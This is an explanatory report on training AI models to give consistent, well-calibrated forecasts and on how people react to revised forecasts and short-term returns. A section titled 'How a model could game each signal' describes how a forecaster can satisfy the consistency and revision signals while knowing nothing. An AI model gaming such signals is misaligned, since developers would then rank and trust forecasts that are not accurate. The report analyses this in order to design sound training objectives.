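Nine agents is a small sample, and some of them used the same underlying model. The measure may also capture more than consistency. If the reviewing model is a good forecaster, it may change poor forecasts more simply because they are further from its own. The size of the repairs would then correlate with accuracy even among agents whose forecasts were consistent. A developer could test this by having the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones and checking whether the correlation persists.

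FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result because its product includes the repair by default. The product draws on a user's earlier forecasts when making a new one, which would help an employee who asks about different deadlines on different days. But FutureSearch's *World Modeling* warns that this pulls later runs towards earlier ones, so a bad first answer could influence later answers.

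FutureSearch suggests using the measure to decide which agents to trust at horizons too long to test, because it doesn't depend on whether a question is about thirty days or thirty years. This suggestion is based on reasoning rather than long-horizon results. The questions resolved within weeks or months, and FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports results for horizons of 30 and 60 days.

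The argument also depends on each forecast being reasonable by itself, so that an agent could be consistently wrong only if all its errors fitted together. That is less reassuring over ten years, because one mistaken assumption can affect every forecast. An agent that overestimates long-run economic growth might give the employee forecasts for the fund, the employer's sales and the risk of layoffs that are all too optimistic but consistent with each other, so the reviewer would find no conflict to correct.

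## Training a model to give predictions that agree

Correcting a model's answers doesn't change the model, so it can make the same mistakes in the next conversation. Training could prevent those mistakes, but it requires known outcomes, and some take years to arrive. A developer can check a one-month forecast for the employee's fund after a month, but has to wait until 2037 to train on the outcome of a ten-year forecast made in January 2027.

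Using old questions doesn't remove the wait for outcomes. A developer could ask a model for a forecast "as of 2016" and compare it with what happened, but the model's training data include information about later years. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which telling models to ignore such information did not reliably work. A fair question has to be about events after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data end. If the data end in mid-2025, a developer at the end of 2026 can score forecasts that look at most eighteen months ahead.

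### Rewarding forecasts by their outcomes

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. For each question, the model saw only news published up to a certain date, then reasoned and gave a probability. A second model then read later news and determined what had happened. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same design. In one of its questions, the model sees news up to 15 January 2026 and predicts whether the US government will announce before 1 March that it is ending or suspending its 50% tariffs on Indian imports.

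The reward was the log score, which is ln(*p*) if the event happened and ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. The model attempted each question four times, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. For example, its four attempts at the layoff question might be 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If there are no layoffs, the rewards are −0.11, −0.22, −0.36 and −0.51, so training favours the reasoning that led to 10% and 20%. If there are layoffs, it favours the reasoning that led to 30% and 40%. Over thousands of questions, these opposing effects cancel out when the probabilities are right.

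Turtel and colleagues tested the result on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 500 they had generated from news. The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error | Brier score, news questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 22 points | 0.243 | 17 points |
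| Median of seven answers from Qwen3-32B | 0.239 | 23 points | 0.248 | 19 points |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 19 points | 0.226 | 17 points |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 10 points | 0.198 | 6 points |

Before training, the smaller model did barely better than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. Training helped far more than taking the median of several answers. But the questions looked only days to several weeks ahead, so the results don't show whether the model's one-year or ten-year forecasts improved too.

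A model can also learn from one outcome by forecasting it on several dates. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model search the news and forecast the same event on several dates before its outcome was known, and scored every forecast against that outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Training on several dates consistently worked better than training on one. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2 because many questions had more than two possible answers. All the forecast dates fell within seven months, so this is still short-range evidence.

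A common version of the training method divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can undo the benefit of a proper score. Suppose the correct probability is 30%, the reward is the negative Brier score, and the model's attempts lie close to 30%. The rewards then vary more when layoffs happen than when they don't, so the division reduces the influence of the cases with layoffs. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training would pull the correct 30% towards about 16%. In their tests, the division made probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the outcome the model rated most likely was the right one, so a developer who tracked only the second measure would miss the problem.

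### Several deadlines in one score

The employee needs answers for three months, one year and three years, and a developer can score all three by adding up their Brier scores. If the true probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ and the assistant reports *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the expected total is

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)².

The assistant controls only the second sum, which is zero when every answer is honest. With true probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%, honest answers have an expected total of 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.55. Reporting 20% for three months raises it to 0.56, and no change to the other two answers can offset the increase. The argument also holds if the deadlines have fixed weights. Hoga and Lehmann discuss the continuous ranked probability score, the version with a deadline at every moment, which is also strictly proper.

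However, the developer must count every deadline whatever happens. If layoffs come in February 2027, all three answers are known at once. If none come, the three-year answer stays open until the end of 2029. So a developer who scores each answer as soon as it is known will see three-year questions end in "yes" long before any can end in "no".

### Why the first answers to arrive are misleading

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a developer writes 100 questions, each about whether a different company will announce layoffs by the end of 2027, and that 30 of the companies do.

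| | Layoffs announced | Ruled out | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 16 | 2 | 82 |
| End of 2027 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

At the end of 2026, the developer trains a model on the 18 questions that have been answered. Only unusual events, such as a takeover, can settle a question as "no" before its deadline, and 16 of the 18 ended in layoffs. The model therefore learns to predict an 89% chance of layoffs when the correct figure is 30%. If the questions are instead about whether each company will *avoid* layoffs, the error is the same size in the opposite direction.

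Hoga and Lehmann call this the "surprisingly early" bias. They avoid it in their own data by using only questions that had to be decided by the time of collection. Developers of training sets need the same rule. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, for example, describes a model trained on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Such a set avoids this bias if the developer selects questions by whether their deadlines have passed, not by whether their answers are known. Discarding unclear cases can cause a milder form of the bias, because it is often easier to confirm that something happened than that it didn't. Turtel and colleagues dropped questions that their second model couldn't answer with confidence.

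The simplest remedy is a fixed window. At the end of 2026, the developer can ask about layoffs by the end of 2026 instead. All 100 questions then have answers, 16 of them "yes". The model learns the correct 16%, but it learns nothing about 2027.

The other remedy keeps the open questions and uses what they already reveal, which is that nothing has happened yet. Statisticians do this routinely when they study how long patients live. Let *h* be the risk of layoffs per quarter, the same for every company and every quarter. A company that announced in its third quarter has probability (1 − *h*)²*h*, and one that got through all four quarters has probability (1 − *h*)⁴. If four companies announced in each quarter of 2026, the 100 companies went through 376 quarters at risk, of which 16 ended in an announcement. Multiplying all the probabilities gives

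*h*¹⁶(1 − *h*)³⁶⁰,

which is largest when *h* = 16/376, or 4.3%. Over eight quarters, that is a 29% chance of layoffs, close to the true 30%. (The two companies taken over count here as having four quiet quarters.)

The same idea works as a reward for a language model. Suppose that in January 2027 the assistant predicts a 10% chance of layoffs within three months, 30% within one year and 50% within three years, and the developer checks at the end of the year. The reward is ln(0.10) if layoffs came in the first quarter, ln(0.20) if they came later in the year and ln(0.70) if there were none. The 50% prediction doesn't affect the reward. Including cases that are still open removes the bias, but it can train the three-year prediction only through an assumption that ties later years to the first, such as a constant risk.

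### Human forecasts as a substitute

A developer who can't wait for outcomes might train a model to imitate good human forecasters. Hoga and Lehmann's tournament data suggest that the model would also learn a bias from them. They compared 775 Metaculus questions to be decided on a scheduled date with 798 about events that could happen any day before the deadline. Metaculus awards reputation points soon after a question is decided, so impatient forecasters gain from overstating the chance of an event that can come early.

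The 202 most active forecasters behaved as if they responded to this incentive. The typical forecast was 32.9% for scheduled events that happened 30% of the time, and 36.4% for unscheduled events that happened equally often. For unscheduled events that happened 70% of the time, it was 79%. The difference between scheduled and unscheduled events remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts made by the same person and balanced the topics.

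Forecasters might also overestimate sudden events regardless of the rewards. On a small set of questions that asked whether an event would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as expected if the incentive distorts them. But overestimating sudden events would also lower these forecasts, so the result doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The median forecast had a horizon of only 118 days. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger distortion over longer periods, but they can't confirm this with their data.

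A model trained on outcomes can acquire the same bias if the training program gives less weight to later rewards, as many reinforcement-learning programs do. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to solve this by giving all rewards on one fixed date, even when the answer is known earlier.

### Penalties for answers that conflict

Conflicts between predictions can be detected before the outcome is known, so they can provide a training signal for predictions about 2036 as quickly as for predictions about next month. Ordinary training probably won't remove these conflicts. Dragonevskiy considers a model that learns to predict text from two kinds of writer who disagree. Suppose half the writers say that layoffs are coming and half say that they aren't. In the first group, 70% write casually, and in the second, 70% write formally. A model that predicts this text perfectly will put the chance of layoffs at 70%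 when asked casually and 30% when asked formally. More text of the same kind won't close the gap, because the training never compares the two answers.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalizing a model during training by the arbitrage profit available from its answers to related questions. The 15% and 10% in the employee example would immediately incur a penalty of 0.025. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role in every question of a set but varying the wording, so that the penalty covers conflicts between paraphrases. Andrews reports no training experiment and stresses that a coherent model can still have terrible beliefs.

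Pres and colleagues propose the more general approach of rewarding whole sets of answers. They describe three ways to do this. A developer can allow only models whose answers agree, subtract a penalty for disagreement from the usual reward, or find the nearest set of answers that agrees and train the model towards it. With the third method, the employee's 15% and 10% could both get a target of 12.5%. All three keep the usual training objective, because otherwise a model could satisfy the rule with trivial answers.

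Dragonevskiy tested a penalty of this kind while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions. The training penalised conflicts between the model's answers to a statement and its negation, and between its answers to the same question in two formats. In the first version, the penalty almost eliminated conflicts over negation, but two of the four runs became much worse at telling true from false. They failed either by answering 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

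The second version added a Brier score on statements whose truth was known.

| Average over ten runs | Without the penalty | With the penalty and the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical conflict over negation | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Conflict between formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new factual questions | 83% | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs were stable. In a further test, the Brier score alone did not reduce conflicts between formats, so that improvement came from the penalty. However, the balance between the score and the penalty is delicate. With the same settings, one of four runs of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, though a few later runs with other settings didn't. None of the questions involved forecasting.

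The closest test of such a penalty for forecasts is by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a reviewer to correct another model's answers. Outcome rewards alone may also improve consistency. *Curating the Future* reports that forecasting training made its model, OpenForecaster-8B, more consistent and more accurate. A developer should therefore check how many conflicts remain after outcome training before adding a penalty for them.

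### Using the next forecast as the target

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, trains a forecast on the forecast that follows it. Let *p* be today's probability of layoffs by 31 December 2027 and *p*′ the model's probability for the same date after next week's news. The update is

new *p* = *p* + *a*(*p*′ − *p*),

where *a* sets the size of the step. Suppose the model says 30% today, and 38% next week after the company reports weak orders. With *a* = 0.1, its answer in situations like today's moves to 30 + 0.1 × 8 = 30.8%. When the question is finally decided, the outcome takes the place of *p*′.

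Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that may follow it (the martingale property), so the method doesn't assume that next week's forecast is right about any one company. If the model forecasts 30% in ten similar situations, and a week later forecasts 45% in four of them and 24% in six, the later forecasts average 32.4%. Repeated updates move the 30% towards that figure.

A model's next forecast, used as a training target, contains much less chance variation than the outcome. For a one-year question that starts at 30%, the outcome has a variance of 0.21, while next week's forecast has a variance of only about 0.004 if information arrives evenly, roughly a fiftieth as much. The developer also gets a new target every week. However, this method spreads errors. If the model's last forecasts before the deadline are 20 points too high, training passes the same error to the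 forecasts before them, and so on back to the first. The outcome corrects the last forecast first, and the correction then moves back one step at a time. On a ten-year question, this correction can't start until the outcome is known, ten years later.

A developer can make two mistakes in setting up the updates. The first is to let *p*′ move as well as *p*, because the model can then also close the gap by ignoring the news. The second is to leave out the cases in which layoffs happened during the interval. In the earlier example, the forecast for 2027 goes from 30% to 22% after a quiet first quarter and to 100% after an announcement. Training only on companies whose questions are still open in April would teach the model to say 22% in January. That forecast is too low, which is the opposite of the error caused by training on early answers.

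Researchers have trained language models with similar methods but have not tested this exact method on dated forecasts. AlphaBet trains on forecasts from several dates but compares each one with the final outcome, not with the next forecast.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained a model to reduce violations of the martingale property. The model answered the same multiple-choice question many times while seeing its earlier answers. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning reduced the early drift without lowering accuracy. The model received no new evidence between answers, so the experiment doesn't show that it would revise its probabilities correctly in response to new evidence.

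Echo, a forecasting system from the company UniPat AI, also trains on events that haven't happened yet. According to BriefGlance's *AI Super-Forecaster*, it continuously generates questions about future events and rewards good reasoning rather than only correct outcomes. Ma and colleagues likewise describe its rewards as based on process. This avoids waiting for outcomes, but the training target is a judgment of the reasoning instead of the next forecast, so it isn't temporal-difference learning. Turtel and colleagues point out that a model used as the judge in such schemes has the same information as the forecaster and can pass on its own biases, whereas an outcome adds information that neither had.

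### Fine-tuning on rational forecasts

If the developer knows the process that generates the data, the model can be trained on the best possible forecast without waiting for outcomes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, did this with the random-series task that Afrouzi and colleagues gave to people. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the last 40 values as numbers and had it predict how the series would change over the next one and two periods. They then regressed its forecast errors on its forecast revisions, which gives a negative slope when a forecaster overreacts.

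Researchers first tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they told the model that it was a sophisticated, rational investor, and in the other, they explained extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it. Then they fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples from new series, with the mathematically best forecast as the answer to each. They trained only a small set of added parameters, under 1% of the total, which cost a few hundred dollars.

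The last column comes from a second experiment, on shares in the S&P 500. The model received a company's last twelve monthly returns, without the company's name or the dates, and predicted the next month's return. The column shows the weight of the latest month in that prediction.

| Qwen3-32B | Slope, persistence 0 | Slope, persistence 1 | Weight on last month's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.456 | −0.260 | 0.394 |
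| Told to be a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 | 0.430 |
| Warned about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.150 | 0.234 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.073 | −0.027 | −0.120 |

When the original model raised its forecast by 10 points in a series with no persistence, the next value came in about 4.6 points below the new forecast. After fine-tuning, the shortfall was 0.7 points (a slope of −0.073), and none of the six slopes differed significantly from zero. The −0.073 slope has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so some overreaction may remain. Part of the original slope could also reflect erratic answers rather than overreaction, since both make it negative, but fine-tuning seems to have reduced their combined effect.

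For the shares, nobody knows the best forecast, so Gao and colleagues trained on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested on 2016 to 2024. When a share fell 5%, the original model lowered its forecast for the next month by about 2 points. The fine-tuned model raised it by 0.6 points, because shares in the training data that had done well recently tended to do slightly worse afterwards. The change of sign shows that the model stopped extrapolating from recent returns, but it doesn't by itself show that the new forecasts are accurate, since they could overstate the reversal.

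Both experiments covered forecasts at most two periods ahead, and the test series came from the same six types as the training series. Longer horizons would be easy to add. With a persistence of 0.6, the best forecast five periods ahead is 0.08 times the latest value, so a developer could generate as many five-period examples as needed. Neither experiment tested whether a model trained on such series would react less to headlines about the employee's company.

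### How a model could game each signal

A model that knows nothing can still satisfy any of the signals that don't need outcomes. Suppose 30% of companies will announce layoffs by the end of 2027. A good forecaster can't tell the companies apart at first, so it gives each a 30% chance. Later news lets it give 10% to half of them and 50% to the other half. The table compares it with three bad forecasters. The last one wrongly gave a 40% chance of layoffs by March, then raised its correct 30% for December to 40% to make the two answers agree.

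| Forecaster | Conflict between answers | Squared change after the news | Brier score after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: 30%, then 10% or 50% | None | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Always says 50% | None | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 30% and never revises | None | 0 | 0.21 |
| Says 40% for December to match a wrong March answer | None | 0 | 0.22 |

A developer who looked only at conflicts and changes would rank the good forecaster last. Asking more varied questions would reveal contradictions in some of the others' predictions. For instance, 50% by March and 50% by December imply a 0% chance of a first announcement between April and December, so also giving 50% for that period is a contradiction. But a model could give 10%, 30% and 50% for every company and still pass every test of coherence.

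Only the Brier score ranks the good forecaster first, so the mixture has to be based on outcomes. Adding the other signals to an outcome score needn't bias the model's forecasts. The true probabilities have the best expected score, never conflict with each other, and equal the average of the forecasts that follow them, so they are the best answer to every part of the mixture, provided the developer holds the later forecast fixed and doesn't penalise change as such.

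Outcomes can also show which of two conflicting answers should change. Suppose the assistant gives a 40% chance that a company will announce layoffs by March and a 30% chance that it will do so by December. With a penalty for conflict alone, lowering the March answer works as well as raising the December answer. If only 10% of companies have announced layoffs by March, training on the outcome score lowers the March answer to 10%, which removes the conflict without changing the December answer.

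This doesn't help much with predictions about the distant future. If training on outcomes has set the assistant's answers at 10% for March and 30% for December, coherence requires only that its answer for the end of 2029 be at least 30%, so it could say 35% or 95% without penalty. Temporal-difference updates would tie that answer to the ones it gives in 2028, but there are no outcomes yet to check those against either.

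Old records could provide some longer-range outcomes if the model can't recognise them. Gao and colleagues removed names and dates from their return histories for this reason. A developer could do the same with company accounts from the 1990s and score three-year and ten-year predictions against what happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests also using past events that a model remembers poorly. For the employee's fund, though, even 120 years of market history contain only twelve separate ten-year returns.

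## Why people overreact to short-term news and revised forecasts

An assistant can revise its predictions by the right amount and still cause an overreaction, because people often read more into a revision than it justifies. People who check their savings frequently also see many small losses, which can make a good long-term investment feel like a bad one.

### People expect a changing forecast to keep changing

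When a forecaster revises a probability, people expect the next revision to move it in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, call this the *trend effect* and report that it persists when people think about the forecast more deliberately by considering reasons.

In the original experiments, 62 Norwegian students read a fictional climate scientist's predictions for 2100 from two reports, one from 2000 and one from 2013. They then guessed what the scientist would predict in a new report ten years later.

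| Prediction for 2100 | Report from 2000 | Report from 2013 | Average guess at the next report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in sea level | 20 cm | 40 cm | 50 cm |
| Rise in sea level | 60 cm | 40 cm | 37 cm |
| Chance of about 3 °C of warming | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Chance of about 3 °C of warming | 80% | 70% | 62% |

Only 16% of the guesses repeated the latest figure. Both groups of students had just read the same figure of 70%, but one group guessed 75% on average and the other guessed 62%. The 13-point difference came from the older report alone.

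This conflicts with the martingale property, under which the scientist's current prediction is the best guess at the next one. The most likely revision can still be a small one in a particular direction, but that can't explain these results, because the two groups expected the same probability of the same event to move in opposite directions.

Expecting further revisions in the same direction would make sense if the forecaster revised too slowly, as professional forecasters seem to do for the current year. To test whether people were allowing for this human tendency, the researchers told some of 243 American adults that a computer model had made the forecasts. In that group, 68% still expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a scientist.

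A trend can also affect how worried people are. In another experiment, the earthquake risk had risen from 20% to 35% in one city and fallen from 60% to 45% in a second. People who read only about the first city were about as worried as people who read only about the second, although the second had the higher risk. An employee who hears that the chance of layoffs has risen to 35% might likewise worry as much as a colleague who hears that it has fallen to 45%.

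The forecasts in these experiments were invented, and participants learned almost nothing about why the forecasts had changed. Some may have assumed that the older figure was included for a reason and tried to use it. The researchers also measured expectations and feelings, not decisions about real money or jobs.

Still, the trend effect is a reason for an assistant not to announce every small update. If its layoff forecast goes from 30% to 33%, the employee may already be preparing for 36%. The change may not reflect any news. If single answers vary at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, two answers to the same question will differ by at least 5 points 48% of the time. Three answers in a row will steadily rise or fall a third of the time, so an employee who asks every week will often see a trend that is only noise.

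### Checking more often shows more losses

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, by common estimates about twice as strongly. *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) uses the term *myopic loss aversion* for the combination of loss aversion and the habit of checking investments often, even when the money is for retirement.

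The employee's fund shows how much checking matters. As before, its yearly log returns average 5% with a standard deviation of 16%. Each check compares the fund's current value with that at the previous check.

| | Checking every month | Checking every year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a check shows a loss | 46% | 38% |
| Losses seen in ten years | 56 | 4 |
| Average gain, counting losing periods as zero | 2.12% | 10.32% |
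| Average loss, counting winning periods as zero | 1.60% | 3.84% |

Suppose a loss of one point hurts as much as a gain of two points pleases. A month in the fund then feels like 2.12 − 2 × 1.60, or −1.1 points, and a year feels like 10.32 − 2 × 3.84, or +2.6 points. The fund is unattractive to a saver who checks every month and attractive to one who checks every year, and it becomes attractive when the time between checks reaches about six months. If neither saver sells, they will have the same amount after ten years.

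Benartzi and Thaler used this idea to explain why stocks have earned so much more than safe assets. If losses on stocks are painful to watch, investors will hold stocks only for a high return. Their simulations matched the historical difference in returns when investors evaluated their portfolios about once a year.

There is some evidence that retail traders, who trade for themselves, have the same tendency. Iqbal, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions*, found it in laboratory markets, then compared each trader's laboratory choices with two years of their daily stock trades. The laboratory behaviour helped predict the real trading but didn't fully capture it.

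### What happened when Israel stopped showing one-month returns

In 2010, Israel's retirement fund regulator banned funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than twelve months. Until then, the official comparison website had shown each fund's return over the past month by default. *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (Shaton, 2017) uses the ban to study how savers respond to the way returns are displayed.

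The ban didn't remove any information. If a fund had returned 12% after twelve months and 10% after thirteen, a saver could divide 1.10 by 1.12 to find that it had lost 1.8% in the latest month, though few people are likely to do this.

Shaton compared about 350 retirement funds with about 1,200 mutual funds, which have a different regulator and could still show one-month returns. The data cover two years on either side of the ban. Trading in the retirement funds fell by roughly a third relative to the mutual funds. Savers had been moving money towards funds that did well in the latest month, but they almost stopped doing so after the ban.

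Savers also moved towards riskier funds. For each standard deviation of extra volatility in a fund, inflows rose by about 20% and outflows fell by about 10%, though the outflow result was less certain. Shaton roughly estimates that the shift could leave an average household with 10% to 20% more at retirement.

Myopic loss aversion predicts the shift to riskier funds, but the ban may have worked in another way. The website still showed a new figure every month. In the fund model, someone who checks the past twelve months' return every month sees 45 losses in ten years, not many fewer than the 56 they would see with one-month returns. Twelve-month returns can even show a loss for longer. If a fund falls 20% in one month and gains 1% in every other month, the loss appears in only one monthly return but in twelve consecutive twelve-month returns.

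Savers may have paid less attention. After the ban, they also responded less to twelve-month returns, even though the website now displayed these by default. Shaton attributes this to twelve-month returns being smoother and less noticeable.

The comparison with mutual funds is imperfect because mutual fund investors began responding more strongly to recent returns at about the time of the ban, which widens the measured gap. Shaton argues that retirement savers would have done the same without the ban, because people pay more attention to their investments when markets rise. The market was then recovering from the 2008 crash, so the study can't show how savers would have reacted if the ban had come just before a fall.

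### An experiment that found no effect on risk-taking

In *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016) gave each of 597 American adults $325 to divide among four real mutual funds for a year, and paid out whatever the investment was worth at the end. They paid half of the participants to look at their weekly returns every week, and the other half to look at their six-month returns twice a year.

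Participants knew how often they would see their returns when they chose their funds, so those in the weekly group should have put less into stocks if they disliked the prospect of frequent losses. The two groups put almost exactly the same share into stocks, and the data rule out an increase of more than 3.6 percentage points from less frequent viewing. There was also no clear effect among the 47% of participants who showed strong loss aversion by turning down an even chance of winning $8 or losing $5.

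Some participants also saw graphs of past returns. Those who saw five-year returns put 4.2 points more into US stocks than those who saw one-year returns, but 6.2 points less into international stocks. So whether showing a longer period makes stocks more attractive depends on what the returns looked like.

Earlier laboratory studies had repeatedly found that people take more risk when they see results less often. To find out why their own result was different, Beshears and colleagues repeated the classic experiment with 160 people. In each round, participants could make a bet with a one-third chance of gaining 250% of the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing all of it. Those who saw their results only after every three rounds bet 15.8 percentage points more of their money than those who saw them after every round.

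The effect vanished when the possible results were a gain of 25% or a loss of 10%, when the returns came from the real history of the US stock market, and when participants had to wait weeks for the results of the original gamble. Beshears and colleagues suggest that the original gamble is unusually easy to picture over three rounds. It is simpler than most real investments, since a person who bets $1 each time and wins once gets back $3.50 for $3, which seems like a safe profit.

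The yearlong experiment was also limited, because the stakes were small compared with a person's retirement savings and participants could look at their accounts whenever they liked. The six-month group visited the website 18 times on average, compared with 61 for the weekly group, so they weren't cut off from short-term news.

Shaton's study covers real retirement savings but relies on a single rule change, while Beshears and colleagues randomly assigned participants but had little money at stake. Together, the studies are stronger evidence that prominent short-term returns encourage trading than that hiding those returns makes people hold more stocks. An assistant that opens every answer about the fund with last month's return may therefore prompt needless trades. Whether the employee should take more risk is a separate question, and someone who may soon lose their salary has good reason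 to hold less in stocks.

### Whether changing a forecast costs trust

Forecasters sometimes hold back a revision because they fear people will trust them less for changing their minds. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn) describes a case from Washington State in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was receding, but they didn't immediately tone down the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

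Burgeno and Joslyn tested the trade-off with 363 students who advised schools on whether to close for snow. For each storm, they saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday, gave their advice, and then learned how much snow had fallen on Wednesday. They rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

| | Average trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's forecast was the same as Monday's | 3.21 | |
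| Tuesday's forecast was different | 3.07 | −0.14 |
| Tuesday's forecast was right | 3.35 | |
| Tuesday's forecast was wrong | 2.93 | −0.42 |

Being wrong reduced trust three times as much as changing the forecast did. Changing the forecast had a significant effect on trust only when the second forecast turned out to be right.

The comparison slightly favours changing the forecast, because the errors were 2 inches and the changes averaged 1.5 inches. The errors also always put the forecast on the wrong side of the six-inch limit for closing schools. But inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did in most cases across Burgeno and Joslyn's three experiments, and they advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

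Holding back a revision also makes the trend effect worse. If an assistant raises its layoff forecast in small steps to look steady, the employee is right to expect further increases, and may then expect them even when a forecast already includes all the news.

These students learned the outcome within minutes, but an employee who asks about the fund's ten-year return will see many revisions before learning whether any prediction was right. Changing a long-term prediction could therefore reduce trust more than the snow experiment suggests, because for years the employee has little else to judge the assistant by.

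Forecasts made at the same time can also disagree, as the assistant's answers do when the employee asks in two conversations on one day. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, gave 349 students two snow forecasts at once from different providers. Disagreement didn't significantly reduce trust, but a wrong forecast lowered it from 3.51 to 2.40. The students used both forecasts to make their own estimates. When the forecasts disagreed, they seemed to take this as a sign of uncertainty, and they advised more cautiously.

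That is sensible when two providers have different information, but less so when one assistant contradicts itself, as with the employee's original 15% and 10%. Such a contradiction is little evidence of how uncertain the employer's situation is. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice this difference, or whether they would trust a single source less for contradicting itself.

### Where evidence on AI advice is missing

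None of these experiments involved an AI assistant. In the closest one, people expected a computer's climate forecasts to keep moving in the same direction, but they read two fixed reports and couldn't ask why the number had changed. The investment studies showed people past returns, not predictions, and the trust studies tested snow forecasts. These experiments therefore don't show how people who ask an assistant about their savings, health or career react when its answer changes.

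An assistant could weaken or strengthen these effects. It can explain that a forecast fell only because three months passed without layoffs, which might stop the employee from expecting another fall. But people can ask it at any hour, and they may ask most often when they are already worried. The employee would then get many noisy answers when they are most likely to act on them.

A developer could test the trend effect by having the assistant tell every participant that the chance of layoffs this year is 22%. It would also tell a randomly chosen half that the figure was 30% last month, and the other half that it was 14%. Participants would then guess next month's figure and decide how much of their savings to move into cash. If those told 14% moved more, the older number would have changed a decision that should depend on the 22%. Running the test with and without an explanation for the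 change would show whether the explanation reduces this effect.

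## How the assistant should state its predictions and their uncertainty

On 1 January 2027 the employee has $50,000 in the fund. During January the fund falls 6%, to $47,000, and the employer reports a bad quarter. On 1 February the employee asks whether their job is in danger and whether they should sell. A poor answer might read:

> Layoffs are a real possibility after results like these, so it would be wise to prepare. Stocks are volatile in the short term but tend to recover in the long run.

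Nothing in the answer is false, but the employee can't do much with it. They don't learn how likely layoffs are, or by when, or how much more the fund might lose. They also can't tell whether the news has changed anything since they asked in January.

### Numbers instead of "a real possibility"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*. He was alarmed to find that a State Department official had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked the analysts, who had all approved the phrase, what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

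Such a misunderstanding can be worse than having no forecast. If the right probability is 65%, a reader who uses that figure has an expected Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 20% has an expected score of 0.43, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by assuming 50%. Fine distinctions between probabilities also seem useful, since Tetlock and colleagues note that the forecasters who make them are often the most accurate.

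The assistant should therefore give the probability of layoffs by a specific date. Suppose the bad quarter happened because a large customer didn't place its usual order, and the assistant thinks it equally likely that the order is late and that the customer has left. It can estimate that probability in each case and average the two.

| Chance of layoffs by the end of | March 2027 | December 2027 | December 2029 |
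|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate on 1 January | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| After a January without layoffs, before the results | 7% | 28% | 48% |
| If the order is only late | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| If the customer has left | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| New estimate | 15% | 40% | 60% |

But the employee asked about their own job, and most people keep their jobs when a company makes cuts. If the employee would have a 20% chance of being cut in a layoff, their chance of losing the job in layoffs announced this year is 8%, up from 6% in January. The assistant should give this figure near the top of its answer.

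### A range for the fund

The assistant should replace "Stocks tend to recover" with an amount and a range. For example, under the earlier fund model, with the average return uncertain by 2 percentage points, there is an 80% chance that the $47,000 will be worth between $44,000 and $52,000 at the end of March 2027, and between $39,000 and $154,000 at the end of 2036.

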